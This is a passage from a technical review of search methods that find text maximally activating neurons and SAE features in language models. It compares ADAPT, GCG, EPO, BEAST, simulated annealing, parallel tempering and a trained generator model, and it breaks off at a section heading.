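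ADAPT scores a text by the activation at its last token, which would cause a problem if it added tokens only at the end. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires only on "foo". Every text in the beam would have to end in "foo", so the search would produce "foo foo foo". ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle, which lets it improve the words that lead up to "foo".

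Starting from so many tokens should also help with features that are inactive on most text. If ADAPT draws its 5,000 starting tokens at random from Gemma's 256,000, and a feature fires on any of 50 related tokens, there is a 63% chance that the draw includes at least one of them. For six random ten-token texts, the chance is only about 1%.

ADAPT then spends 25 rounds improving the texts from the beam searches. Each round has four steps:

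1. It chooses at random, with equal probability, between two kinds of replacement. One kind comes from a gradient shortlist, as in GCG. The other comes from the model's own predictions for that position and requires no gradient.
2. It makes 32 variants of each text. It normally works on ten texts, but on 20 in rounds that need no gradient, because those rounds take less computation.
3. It scores each variant by its activation minus a fluency penalty.
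4. It chooses which variants to keep.

The score in the third step is

f(t) − λₖ · max(0, C(t) − τ)

where C(t) is the text's cross-entropy, τ is a threshold below which there is no penalty, and λₖ is the weight of the penalty in round k:

λₖ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(k − k_mid)))

The weight starts low and rises towards λ_max, which was 3 in this test. It passes half that value in round k_mid, and s sets how steeply it rises. The search can therefore prioritise high activation first and fluency later.

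In the fourth step, ADAPT treats the texts from each beam search as a separate group. It reserves two places per group for that group's best texts. The remaining places go to the texts that improved most on their group's previous best, but no group may take more than twice its proportional share of these places.

The invented neuron shows why protected places help. Suppose one group contains "red car", with an activation of 4, and another contains "New car", with an activation of 2. A search with only one place would keep "red car" and get stuck. ADAPT keeps both, and a single swap turns "New car" into "New York", with an activation of 9. However, ADAPT also spends computation on weak groups that may never lead to a higher activation.

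### ADAPT against three other searches

The plain beam search in the comparison is BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024. It adds tokens at the end and never revises earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of the 486 features on which the first method in each pair found the higher activation, regardless of fluency.

| Pair | Features won by the first method |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
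| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

In every layer, ADAPT's average activation ratio was at least as high as that of the best other method. ADAPT beat GCG on about 342 of the 486 features. On the other 144 or so, GCG found a text with higher activation, so ADAPT had not reached the global optimum on those features.

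GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different features. GCG did better in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. Features in early layers may depend more on particular tokens, which GCG can use gradients to find anywhere in the vocabulary, even when the model would never predict them. Features in later layers may depend more on a coherent context, which BEAST gets from the model's predictions. ADAPT uses both gradients and predictions, which would explain why its results varied less between layers.

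The researchers also counted successes, using an arbitrary cut-off at fifth place in the activation ranking. ADAPT succeeded on many features where GCG failed, but GCG succeeded on hardly any where ADAPT failed. So when GCG's text beat ADAPT's, usually both searches had succeeded or both had failed.

These results do not show which part of ADAPT matters most, because Cardoso and colleagues did not run it without the beam searches, the model-predicted swaps or the protected groups. In further experiments, they looked for weaknesses in GCG that ADAPT is meant to fix, but these experiments give only indirect evidence that the fixes work.

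ADAPT's texts can be informative even when they are ungrammatical. When the researchers used ADAPT to activate a feature for the Marvel films and a feature for magnets at the same time, it produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". The neighbouring words "Stark" and "magnet" cover both topics, since Tony Stark is a Marvel character.

### The methods did not have equal budgets

The researchers report that a run took about 80 seconds but do not say that the four methods had the same amount of computation. We can estimate how many texts each one tested from its settings:

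| Method | Rounds | Texts tested per feature | Use of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 | 9,600 | Every round |
| EPO | 50 | 9,600 | About half of its changes |
| BEAST | 10 | Up to 41,000 | None |
| ADAPT | 25, after the beam searches | At least 25,000 | About half of its rounds |

ADAPT's total is higher if each of its three beams holds 30 texts, rather than the three holding 30 in total, or if it extended all 5,000 starting tokens before discarding any. These counts only roughly indicate the amount of computation, because the beam searches test many texts of just a few tokens and calculating gradients takes extra work.

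ADAPT thus tested at least two and a half times as many texts as GCG. This can't be the only reason ADAPT won, because BEAST also tested far more texts than GCG and still lost to GCG on 56% of features. But with even the minimum number of texts that ADAPT tested, GCG could have run 16 starts of 1,600 texts each instead of six. The comparison also gave GCG only 50 rounds per start, a sixth of the number that Thompson and colleagues used for EPO.

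### Why *ContextBench* ranks GCG below EPO

Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, but in *ContextBench*, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Both studies used SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, though they counted different texts and divided the computation differently.

The most obvious difference is *ContextBench*'s fluency rule, which excluded 60% of GCG's texts and 10% of EPO's. For about a fifth of the features, none of GCG's texts passed. Those features do not seem to count as wins for EPO, because the percentages fit a comparison on about 80 features. But on the rest, GCG had only one or two texts per feature against EPO's seven or eight.

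The rule does not fully explain EPO's lead over GCG. When *ContextBench* included all texts, the average activation relative to the top dataset example was still 3.33 for EPO and 2.18 for GCG. EPO's average includes texts that gave up activation for fluency, so one would expect it to be lower than GCG's if the searches were otherwise equally good.

The other main difference is how each method used its population. *ContextBench* ran EPO with a population of eight and GCG as EPO with a population of one. If each text received the same number of variants, EPO tested eight times as many as GCG. Cardoso and colleagues instead gave GCG six independent starts and reported the best result, while EPO used its population of six for texts with different weights on fluency. They acknowledge that this compares the best of six GCG searches with something closer to a single EPO search.

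The choice of layers probably also hurt GCG. The Gemma features in *ContextBench* come from layer 15 and above, and Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG did worse in later layers. But they also report that EPO underperformed throughout, so the choice of layers alone is unlikely to have reversed the ranking.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They used both methods to search for 32 tokens whose internal state matched a given one, allowing GCG 76,800 candidate texts per target and EPO 76,500. GCG was ahead by 0.034 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.067) on cosine similarity, which both methods were maximising. They then subtracted the model's average internal state from both states being compared, so that a text gained nothing from what most texts have in common. With this change, EPO was ahead by 0.006, well within the margin of error.

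EPO and GCG matched the target about equally well with nearly equal numbers of candidates. EPO's texts were far more fluent, with an average cross-entropy of 4.91 compared with 13.22 for GCG, which is about the level of random tokens. But EPO took 3.4 times as long, mostly because it had to compute the cross-entropy of its candidates. In the same computing time, GCG could have had about three starts for every EPO run.

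The test covered only 64 targets, all internal states rather than SAE features. It still suggests that the other two studies ranked the methods in opposite orders mostly because they set the methods up differently and counted different texts. A researcher who wants the highest activation should probably use the computation for independent GCG starts, and one who wants readable text should use EPO.

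### How well the gradient picks replacements

GCG estimates the effect of replacing a token by assuming that the slope at the current text stays the same all the way to the new text. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses gradients to find tokens that a model handles abnormally, points out that this kind of approximation is most accurate close to the starting point. For small distances, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings. Distant tokens can also have the largest estimated changes, so the top of GCG's ranking may contain many tokens whose estimates are unreliable.

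Cardoso and colleagues measured how useful the gradient ranking is on 50 features chosen from all six layers. For each feature, they took the saved texts from the best and the worst of GCG's six searches. They generated 64 new variants using a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and another 64 using the model's predictions. They then recorded the gradient rank of every replacement that raised the activation.

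The gradient was not a good guide to which tokens on the shortlist would help. Improvements were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, so a token at the top was only slightly more likely to help than one near the bottom. It was more likely to help a lot, however, and the top ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain.

The gradient still seems useful for narrowing 256,000 tokens down to about a thousand, but poor at ordering that thousand. A shortlist of 1,024 tokens is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so even its last token ranks very high overall. When the researchers drew replacements from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens that the gradient ranked highly.

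The model's own predictions led to improvements that GCG would have missed. Some of the tokens that improved the text had a high gradient rank, but many ranked in the middle, and a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked near the very bottom. GCG would almost never shortlist the tokens in this cluster, so it can stall at a text that a full stop or a line break would improve. The size of the cluster may partly reflect how many such tokens the researchers tested, because language models predict punctuation often.

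The experiment pools texts from every stage of the search, so it doesn't show how often a run stalls because GCG's shortlist misses helpful replacements. Early in a run, many replacements help, so missing some does little harm. Testing only the final texts would show whether GCG had stopped at real local optima or had just run out of good candidates on its shortlist.

ADAPT's random choice between the two kinds of swap is a sensible response to these findings, because the model's predictions can introduce tokens that the gradient ranks too low for the shortlist, and the gradient can introduce strange tokens that no language model would predict.

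### Three runs from the same starting text

GCG's result depends on both its starting text and its random draws. To separate the two effects, Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from identical starts on 50 features, mostly difficult ones from the last three of the six layers. They defined a feature's difficulty as 1 divided by the average activation ratio over all six GCG searches and all 50 rounds. A feature whose searches averaged a quarter of the top example's activation had a difficulty of 4.

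They ran GCG three times on every feature from each of two starting texts used in the main comparison. These were text written by a language model, which had led to the highest average activation of the six starts, and a row of random tokens, which had led to the lowest.

Runs from the same ten starting tokens differed only in their random draws of candidates, but the median gap between their final activations was 0.20 of the top dataset example's activation. If that example reaches 40, two such runs might end at 24 and 32.

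If the results from one start follow a bell curve, the median gap of 0.20 between the best and worst of three runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of six runs would be about 0.16 above the average run. This gain is probably a large part of GCG's advantage over EPO in the main comparison, where GCG ran six independent searches.

Going from six runs to 16, which would roughly match ADAPT's minimum budget, would add only about another 0.06. But the results may well not follow a bell curve. If most runs miss the feature's pattern and a few find it, extra runs could help much more. Runs from different starting texts may also vary more than runs from the same one.

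Cardoso and colleagues conclude that GCG tends to fall into different local minima depending on its path. That may be true, but each run tested only 1,600 variants, while a ten-token text has about 2.6 million variants that differ from it by one token, so some of the weaker runs may still have been improving slowly when their 50 rounds ended.

The model-written starting text led to a higher activation in only 62% of comparisons. If there was one comparison for each of the 50 features, that is a split of 31 to 19, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the two starting texts were equally good. The experiment also tested only one text of each kind, and the researchers chose these two texts because they had been the best and worst of six in earlier runs. The results are therefore weak evidence that model-written starting texts are better in general.

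This matters for ADAPT because its beam searches are meant to provide better starting texts. But those searches look for a text that already activates the feature in question, while this experiment used the same model-written text for every feature.

### A fluency penalty makes the search worse

Gibberish texts might include many local optima that trap a search. If so, penalising gibberish could smooth the search landscape and lead to higher activations as well as more readable text. Thompson and colleagues had similarly argued that EPO's range of penalties helps it avoid local optima.

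To test this, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG with an added penalty on the same 50 difficult features, using penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set. Any smoothing was too weak to make up for the activation lost by adding a second goal to the search.

The result does not rule out smoothing altogether, and Thompson and colleagues' suggestion remains untested. A penalty changes which text is best, so the search may end with lower activation even if it never gets stuck. A test of whether the penalty removes local optima could apply it for the first half of a run and then switch it off. The experiment also used one fixed weight for each search, whereas EPO uses several weights at once and lets texts move between them.

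ADAPT instead starts with a weak penalty and ends with a strong one. This fits the finding that an early penalty hinders the search, but the researchers did not compare this schedule with others.

Fluency does not always reduce the score much. In the comparison by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, EPO's texts had a cross-entropy 8.3 lower than GCG's while scoring at most a few hundredths lower on cosine similarity. It may be easier to combine fluency with a high score in 32 tokens than in ten. Matching a whole internal state may also favour fluent text, since the state came from a fluent passage.

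### Whether people can recognise the feature

A higher activation helps a researcher only if the text makes it easier to see what the feature responds to. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of whom co-wrote the paper, to judge texts for the 50 difficult features and ten others with an activation ratio above 1.

For each feature, the raters saw a written explanation, the top dataset examples, and three texts in random order. The texts came from GCG, GCG with a fluency weight of 1, and ADAPT. The raters used this scale:

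| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No visible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but no clear pattern |
| 3 | A pattern that makes sense only with the explanation and examples |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that matches the examples |

The raters agreed far more than they would by chance, but they often gave different ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

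For GCG's texts, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% (0.645²) of the variation in the ratings. The great majority of texts that activated a feature more than its top dataset example were easy to interpret, even though nothing in GCG favours fluency. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. The correlation may be somewhat inflated because the researchers added ten features with high activations to a set of mostly difficult ones, and such extremes tend to raise a correlation.

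The fluency penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. It seemed only to narrow their range slightly, without shifting them towards better interpretability. Raters scored ADAPT's texts significantly higher than the others. They did not know which method had produced each text, but ADAPT uses more of the model's own predictions, so an author who had seen many of its texts might have recognised the style.

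These ratings suggest that GCG's texts are often hard to interpret because the search stopped too soon, rather than because the texts lack fluency. A text that activates a feature weakly may contain only part of the feature's pattern, or none of it, since SAE directions overlap and a text about something else can also activate the feature slightly. If the search stops at such a text, a researcher may learn nothing from it about the feature's main subject. An activation ratio well below 1 is a sign that this may have happened, so it makes sense to run the search again before trying to interpret the text.

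The link between activation and interpretability may be weaker for other targets. All 486 features come from SAEs trained on one small model, and SAEs are designed so that each feature responds to one thing. If an ordinary neuron responds to several unrelated things, the text that activates it most may be a confusing mix of them.

The raters also had an easier task than a researcher studying an unknown feature, because they were given the explanation. References to magnets, for example, are much easier to spot in a jumble of tokens if you are looking for them. A harder test would ask people to guess the feature from the text alone, and would then check whether their guesses predict where it fires.

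Finally, a rating of 5 means that a text resembles the top dataset examples, which are the passages that activate the feature most strongly in a corpus of 4.7 million tokens. These passages may not be typical of the feature's ordinary, weaker activations. The scale also penalises a search that corrects a wrong explanation. For example, Shabalin and colleagues' texts about meetings would have scored badly against the original description of that feature as responding to something being prohibited.

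## Accepting worse prompts: annealing and parallel tempering

Most of the searches described so far move to a worse text only by accident, if at all. Simulated annealing and parallel tempering do so by design, with a probability the researcher controls. This can take a search across the dip between "red car" and "New York", but in a space of 10^56 texts it can also lead to text that doesn't activate the neuron.

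### The Metropolis rule

Both methods rest on a rule that physicists have used since 1953. At each step, the search picks a random neighbour t′ of the current text t. If t′ has at least as high an activation, the search moves there. If not, it still moves with probability

exp((f(t′) − f(t)) / T)

where T is the temperature, which plays a different role from the Gumbel-softmax temperature.

In the four-phrase table, going from "red car" to "New car" lowers the activation by 2 units. The search accepts this step with probability 0.135 at temperature 1 and 0.018 at temperature 0.5. The step from "New car" to "New York" raises the activation, so the search always accepts it. If each step proposes one of the two neighbours at random, the search takes an average of 24 steps to get from "red car" to "New York" at temperature 1, and 194 steps at temperature 0.5.

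The search can also leave "New York", so the researcher must record the best text found so far. In the long run, the search spends time on each text in proportion to exp(f(t)/T). At temperature 1, it spends 99.2% of its time on "New York" and 0.7% on "red car". At temperature 5, the shares are 55% and 20%.

### Too many bad texts

A real vocabulary makes this much harder, because bad texts far outnumber good ones. Suppose that one 12-token text has an activation of 10 and the others have an activation of 0. At temperature 1, the best text has a weight of e^10, or about 22,000, while the others have a combined weight of 2.4 × 10^56, so the search would almost never visit the best text. The temperature has to fall to about 0.077 before the search spends half its time there, and at that temperature it accepts a drop of 2 about once in 190 billion tries.

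Real neurons are probably easier than this. Thompson and colleagues' neuron responds strongly to many texts that end in "for example". If two particular tokens at the end are enough for an activation of 10, whatever comes before them, then one text in 2.5 billion is good. The search then spends half its time on good texts at a temperature of 0.46, where it accepts a drop of 2 in activation about 1.3% of the time. So the fewer tokens a neuron depends on, the more useful the Metropolis rule should be. A fluency penalty might also help by keeping the search away from most gibberish, although Cardoso and colleagues found that it made GCG worse.

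### Cooling, and what the theory guarantees

Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, trace it to papers from 1983 and 1985 that imitated the slow cooling of a solid, which settles into its lowest-energy state as it freezes. If the temperature is low throughout, the search can take far too long to escape the first local optimum it reaches.

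Geman and Geman gave one of the first proofs, in 1984, that annealing finds the global optimum if it cools slowly enough. Hajek worked out exactly how slowly in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). Take the schedule

T(k) = d / ln k

where k is the number of the step. The probability that the search is at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if d is at least the depth of the deepest trap. The depth of a trap is the smallest drop that a search must accept on its way from there to a global optimum. For "red car" it is 2, because the route through "New car" is less costly than the one through "red York".

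A rough argument shows where the condition comes from. In a trap of depth D, the chance of escaping at step k is about exp(−D/T(k)), which equals k^(−D/d). If d = D, the chances are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so the search keeps escaping the trap, however late it is. If d is smaller than D, the sum is finite, and the search may stay in the trap forever.

This schedule is too slow to be practical. If the deepest trap has a depth of 5, the temperature at step k must be at least 5/ln k. It can't fall to 0.5 until about step 22,000, or to 0.25 until about step 485 million, and each step needs a run of the model. At the speed of Thompson and colleagues' EPO runs, 485 million texts would take 15 days. A single chain would take longer, because EPO gets that speed by testing many texts at once, which a single chain can't do. Reaching 0.077 would take about 10^28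 steps.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis argue that the guarantee is weak because the constants in the known bounds are often larger than the number of possible solutions. The theory therefore doesn't show that annealing is better than trying every solution in turn. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also knew of no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than holding it constant.

In practice, people cool much faster and give up the guarantee. *Simulated Annealing for Optimization of Graphs and Sequences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used annealing to paraphrase sentences by replacing, inserting and deleting words. The temperature started at 0.03 and fell by 0.0003 per step, so after 100 steps it reached zero and the search became a hill climb.

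Annealing has an advantage over restarts when a problem has many independent parts, each with its own trap. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example of Hajek's in which the parts are also identical. Annealing at a suitable temperature can escape the traps one at a time, whereas a restarted greedy search needs a start that avoids all of them. With ten copies of the four-phrase table, only 5.6% of random starts would avoid "red car" in every copy. A long text with several separate triggers for the same neuron might have a somewhat similar structure.

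By 1992, annealing had a mixed record on practical problems. On the travelling salesman problem, it consistently beat repeated local searches that changed two or three links of the route at a time, but consistently lost to the Lin–Kernighan method, which decides at each step how many links to change. Making larger, well-chosen changes helped more on this problem than accepting worse solutions.

### Letting the gradient propose

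If only one of a 12-token text's 600,000 or so neighbours leads out of a trap, a search that proposes neighbours at random needs about 416,000 steps for an even chance of proposing it once. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, therefore let the gradient choose the proposals. Their method, Gibbs with Gradients, uses the same estimate as GCG for the effect of replacing token a with token b at position i, and proposes that replacement with a probability proportional to

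exp((g(i, b) − g(i, a)) / 2)

Dividing by 2 keeps the method from favouring steep improvements so heavily that it would hardly ever propose reversing them.

The way back matters because the Metropolis rule assumes that the search is as likely to propose t′ from t as t from t′. If it isn't, the search spends too much time on the texts that the gradient favours. The Metropolis–Hastings correction fixes this by multiplying the exponential in the acceptance probability by

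q(t | t′) / q(t′ | t)

where q(t′ | t) is the probability of proposing t′ from t.

The correction can make it harder for the search to escape a local optimum. In the four-phrase table, with perfect estimates and a temperature of 1, the method proposes "New car" from "red car" 62% of the time. It proposes the reverse move only 8% of the time, because "New York" is so much better, so the correction cuts the probability of accepting "New car" from 0.135 to 0.016. Somebody who wants only the highest activation, and doesn't care how often the search visits each text, could reasonably leave the correction out. They would lose the guarantee, but it has little practical use.

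Gibbs with Gradients still changes one token at a time. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) points out that this can be slow, that allowing larger changes soon requires too much computation, and that a linear estimate misses interactions between positions, such as the one between "New" and "York".

*A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) introduces a sampler that can change many positions at once with little computation. It computes one gradient, then draws a new value for every position independently, with a penalty on values far from the current one. Without that penalty, it would propose "New York" directly from "red car" in about 5% of steps at temperature 1, and the correction would always accept the proposal. This proposal would be rarer with a full vocabulary, because "New" and "York" would each have about 50,000 alternatives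 instead of one, and the gradient at "red car" makes both words less likely to be drawn.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their sampler without the correction, which halves the number of gradients it computes but biases how often it visits each solution. The bias vanishes as the steps get smaller if the score is quadratic, and stays small if the score is nearly quadratic. They also warn that gradients can be useless. In one of their examples, the variable can take only two values, and the slope is zero at both although one scores higher.

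### When to turn the temperature back up

Gradient-guided annealing can stall, producing new solutions that differ a lot from one another but have almost the same score. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Reheated Gradient-based Discrete Sampling for Combinatorial Optimization*, call this "wandering in contours". On one graph problem, the search improved quickly for about 4,000 of its 10,000 steps before it began to wander.

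They blame misleading gradients combined with a low temperature, and they demonstrate the effect of temperature on a tiny problem with two switches, both initially off. Turning on either one alone makes the score worse, but turning on both gives the best score, as in the "red car" trap. They gave three gradient-guided samplers 20 steps to escape and repeated this 100,000 times at each temperature. For all three, the share of runs that escaped fell sharply as the temperature fell.

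Li and Zhang reheat the search when its score has changed by less than a set amount for a set number of consecutive steps. They raise the temperature to a level where the search can accept worse solutions again, then cool it once more. The new temperature must be high enough to have an effect, but not so high that the search becomes a random walk. They report better results than earlier samplers on a range of combinatorial problems.

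Reheating disrupts the search less than restarting from random text, because the search continues from its current text. Reheating wouldn't help with an SAE feature that is inactive on all the nearby texts. Moving between two texts with zero activation doesn't lower the activation, so the search accepts every such move at any temperature and is already a random walk.

### Several temperatures at once

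Parallel tempering needs no schedule for cooling or reheating. It runs several searches, called chains, at different fixed temperatures and lets them exchange texts. The hot chains explore widely while the coldest stays close to good texts, and a promising text can pass from a hot chain to a colder one.

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, use it to find better instructions for a language model. They minimise an energy,

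U(t) = −log P(t) − Σ log P(yᵢ | t, xᵢ)

The first term is low when the instruction t is fluent. The second is low when the model, given t and an example input xᵢ, is likely to produce the right output yᵢ.

Replacing the second term of BayesPO's energy with −f(t) would give n · C(t) − f(t), which is EPO's objective with the sign reversed and a fluency weight of n. For 12 tokens, that weight is larger than any of the eight EPO uses, so anyone adapting BayesPO to neurons would need to rescale the terms.

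Each chain visits the instruction's positions in random order. At each one, it computes a gradient, draws a replacement token that the gradient favours and that isn't too far from the current one, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings test. A replacement that passes takes effect before the chain moves to the next position. Zhou and Ou decided against changing all the positions at once because the energy then jumps so much that the chain rejects nearly every proposal.

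After each pass, two chains at neighbouring temperatures may swap texts, with probability

min(1, exp((1/Tᵢ − 1/Tⱼ)(U(tᵢ) − U(tⱼ))))

For the invented neuron, the energy is the negative of the activation. Suppose a chain at temperature 1 holds "red car" and a chain at temperature 2 holds "New York". The exponent is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so they always swap. If the prompts are the other way round, the exponent is −2.5 and the chains swap only 8% of the time. The hot chain accepts the step from "red car" to "New car" with probability 0.37, nearly three times as often as the cold chain. Swaps need almost no extra computation, because the chains have already computed both energies.

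### A missing line of poetry

Zhou and Ou tested the method on a passage with a known answer, taken from Li Bai's poem "Quiet Night Thought". The text introduced two lines from the poem, left a gap of six tokens, and ended with the poem's last line, "I lower my head and think of home." The correct text for the gap is the third line, "I raise my head and gaze at the bright moon." The search started from the poem's first line, about moonlight before the bed, which the model had generated for the gap.

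A search that changes one token at a time has difficulty escaping this local optimum. Both lines are famous, so the model assigns them very high probability, but a mixture of the two is neither famous nor likely. A single chain at temperature 1 stayed close to the first line, which remained its best text. With nine chains at temperatures from 1 to 2, the search found the third line within 4,000 passes.

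Zhou and Ou conclude that exchange between temperatures explains the difference in results. They may be right, but nine chains also do nine times as much work as one. They don't report what nine separate chains at temperature 1 would have found, or the best text that one chain at temperature 2 would have visited. The experiment also uses only one poem, with a starting text chosen to trap the search.

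### Lower energy, lower accuracy

The larger test covered 24 small tasks, such as giving the second letter of a word or translating it into Spanish. Zhou and Ou started from instructions that a language model had written using APE, an existing method, and refined them with eight chains for 1,000 passes. They calculated the energy from only six examples per task. Average accuracy on separate test questions rose from 60.04% to 63.23%.

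Much of that gain came from one task, giving the second letter, where accuracy rose from 10% to 63% after the search removed most of a confusing request for the second-to-last letter. The new instruction still mentions a second-to-last letter. Over the other 23 tasks, the average gain was about one percentage point. Across all 24 tasks, accuracy rose on 13, fell on nine and stayed the same on two. If the method had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 13 to nine would occur about half the time.

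The search did reduce the energy, and by a lot. Lower energy just didn't reliably mean higher accuracy:

| Task | Energy before | Energy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter | 178 | 91 | 10% | 63% |
| Word in context | 236 | 129 | 8% | 34% |
| Starting with | 191 | 141 | 33% | 14% |
| Membership | 324 | 147 | 81% | 49% |

The "membership" task, picking the animals from a list, had the largest fall in energy in this table and the largest fall in accuracy of all 24 tasks. Its new instruction added a condition on length that probably fitted the six examples by coincidence, a problem that a better optimiser would have made worse.

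A neuron's activation is an exact number for a given text, so a search that maximises it can't overfit a handful of examples in this way. But a text with a good score can still mislead the researcher. In one of Zhou and Ou's successes, an instruction to "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant" raised accuracy from 51% to 66% on a task about naming the larger of two animals. Anyone who tried to infer the task from that instruction would get it wrong.

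The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 tokens, eight chains and 1,000 passes, it tests 160,000 replacements and computes at least one gradient for each. An EPO run by Thompson and colleagues needed about 2,400 gradients, because each gradient supplied 32 candidates. Zhou and Ou say their method is roughly ten times slower than APE and suggest it mainly for instructions that people will use many times.

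### Inputs that cause rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling on a quantity closer to a neuron's activation. The paper estimates the probability that a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next token, when the true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers limited each estimate to about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain random sampling would rarely have produced the token.

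They instead sampled inputs that were more likely to produce it, with probabilities proportional to

p(x) · exp(M(x) / T)

Here p(x) is the input's original probability and M(x) is the model's score for the token. To propose a change, they chose a random position and drew a new token using the gradient, an idea they took from GCG. They then reweighted the results to correct for having sampled unusual inputs. The Metropolis–Hastings correction is essential here because the reweighting works only if the sampler visits each input with the intended frequency.

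ARC compared Metropolis–Hastings with a simpler method that also used gradients but chose every token independently. The simpler method gave better estimates on the smaller models but worse ones on the larger models. The researchers think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Their example is a score that is high only when the last two tokens are the same, which choosing tokens independently cannot capture.

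M(x) is the same kind of number that Poerner and colleagues maximised in the final layer of their caption model, so the sampler could in principle search for the input that most activates a neuron with little change. But ARC measured the accuracy of the probability estimates rather than how high the scores went, and the largest model had only four layers.

### Annealing against greedy search

Several studies have compared annealing directly with greedy search on text or on other discrete choices. The results don't favour either one consistently.

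Liu and colleagues report that annealing beat hill climbing in their work on paraphrases and molecules. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Plum*, found no clear winner. They edited the phrases of an instruction by deleting, adding, swapping or paraphrasing them, and measured accuracy on eight tasks with two possible answers each:

| Model and limit | Hill climbing | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage, 50 rounds | 56.25% | 54.92% |
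| GPT-3 Babbage, 8,000 calls | 55.21% | 56.87% |
| GPT-2 Large, 45 minutes | 53.83% | 53.92% |
| Phi-2 | 54.46% | 54.54% |
| TinyLlama | 51.71% | 52.25% |

In the first row, annealing did worse with 13,900 model calls than with 8,000. Extra calls shouldn't hurt a search that keeps its best result, unless it is overfitting the examples, so chance probably explains a good part of these gaps. The best method on GPT-3, at about 59.7%, built new instructions from pieces of several earlier ones. Recombination doesn't always help, though. When Liu and colleagues replaced annealing with a genetic algorithm that spliced sentences together, their main quality score fell from 12.0 to 6.4 on one dataset, because few of the spliced sentences were fluent enough to be kept.

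*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) makes the strongest case against annealing. Li ran greedy search and annealing three times each on two tasks, using a large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the results of each round and propose the next change. For rules that classify breast tumours, greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy and annealing 94.1%, a difference of about two of the 114 test cases. For the settings of a program that predicts income, the two methods' results were practically identical. Annealing needed about twice as many rounds or evaluations on both tasks.

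Li's explanation is that a knowledgeable proposer stays within a small region of sensible options, which may contain only one peak. If so, there is no local optimum to escape, and accepting worse options wastes time. Li expects annealing to do better where local optima are sharper or the proposer knows less. A token search guided by gradients seems to fit that description, since Cardoso and colleagues found that a high rank on GCG's shortlist is only weak evidence that a token will help. EPO with GPT-4o's rewriting is closer to Li's setting.

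These studies all optimise a model's outputs or its score on a task, not the activation of a neuron inside it, so they are indirect evidence about how well annealing or tempering would work for neurons. Greedy search from a single start would also be too weak a baseline. Eight tempered chains use at least as much computation as eight independent runs of GCG, and Thompson and colleagues' sixty runs showed how much the best of several starts can gain without tempering. A fair test would give tempering and independent restarts of GCG the same total number of model runs on the same neurons. It would include some neurons where reaching the best text requires changing two tokens together, since tempering ought to have an advantage there.

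## A model trained to write strongly activating text

Every search described so far has to start again for each new neuron. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained a language model to take any direction in another model's internal state and write text that activates it. Most of the computation happens during training, so a new target needs only a few seconds of sampling. They call the trained model a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM.

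### Feeding a direction to a language model

The model they wanted to interpret was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and the MAEM began as a copy of it. A direction in its internal state is a list of 5,120 numbers, which nobody can usefully type into a prompt. The researchers therefore add it to the copy's own internal state, at a placeholder token just after the second layer:

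r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here r is the state at the placeholder, v is the direction, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. The added vector is always as long as r, so the length of v doesn't affect the strength of the signal.

The MAEM then writes a text x, and the researchers run the original Qwen on it with nothing added. The score is the highest cosine similarity between v and the internal state at any token of the text:

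s(v, x) = max cos(v, hₜ), over all tokens t of x

where hₜ is Qwen's state at token t in layer 42. Only the words reach the original model, so anyone can check a text by running the model on it once.

### Training by imitation, then by reward

In the supervised stage, the MAEM learnt to predict a text from its direction, using 8 million pairs. Half of the pairs matched an internal state with the 8 to 64 tokens of web text that had produced it. The other half matched an SAE feature's direction with a corpus passage that strongly activated the feature. This stage taught the model to imitate corpus text, which may not be the highest-scoring text.

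Reinforcement learning then trained the MAEM directly on the score. In each of 300 steps, the MAEM wrote eight texts for each of 2,048 directions. The reward was the highest cosine similarity over the last 16 tokens, minus a tiny penalty for length. Training made a text more likely if it scored above the average of its group of eight, and less likely if it scored below.

That comes to about 4.9 million texts, as many as GCG tested across all 64 of its targets in the comparison below. But the MAEM can apply what it learnt to directions it wasn't trained on.

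### Where the search can still get stuck

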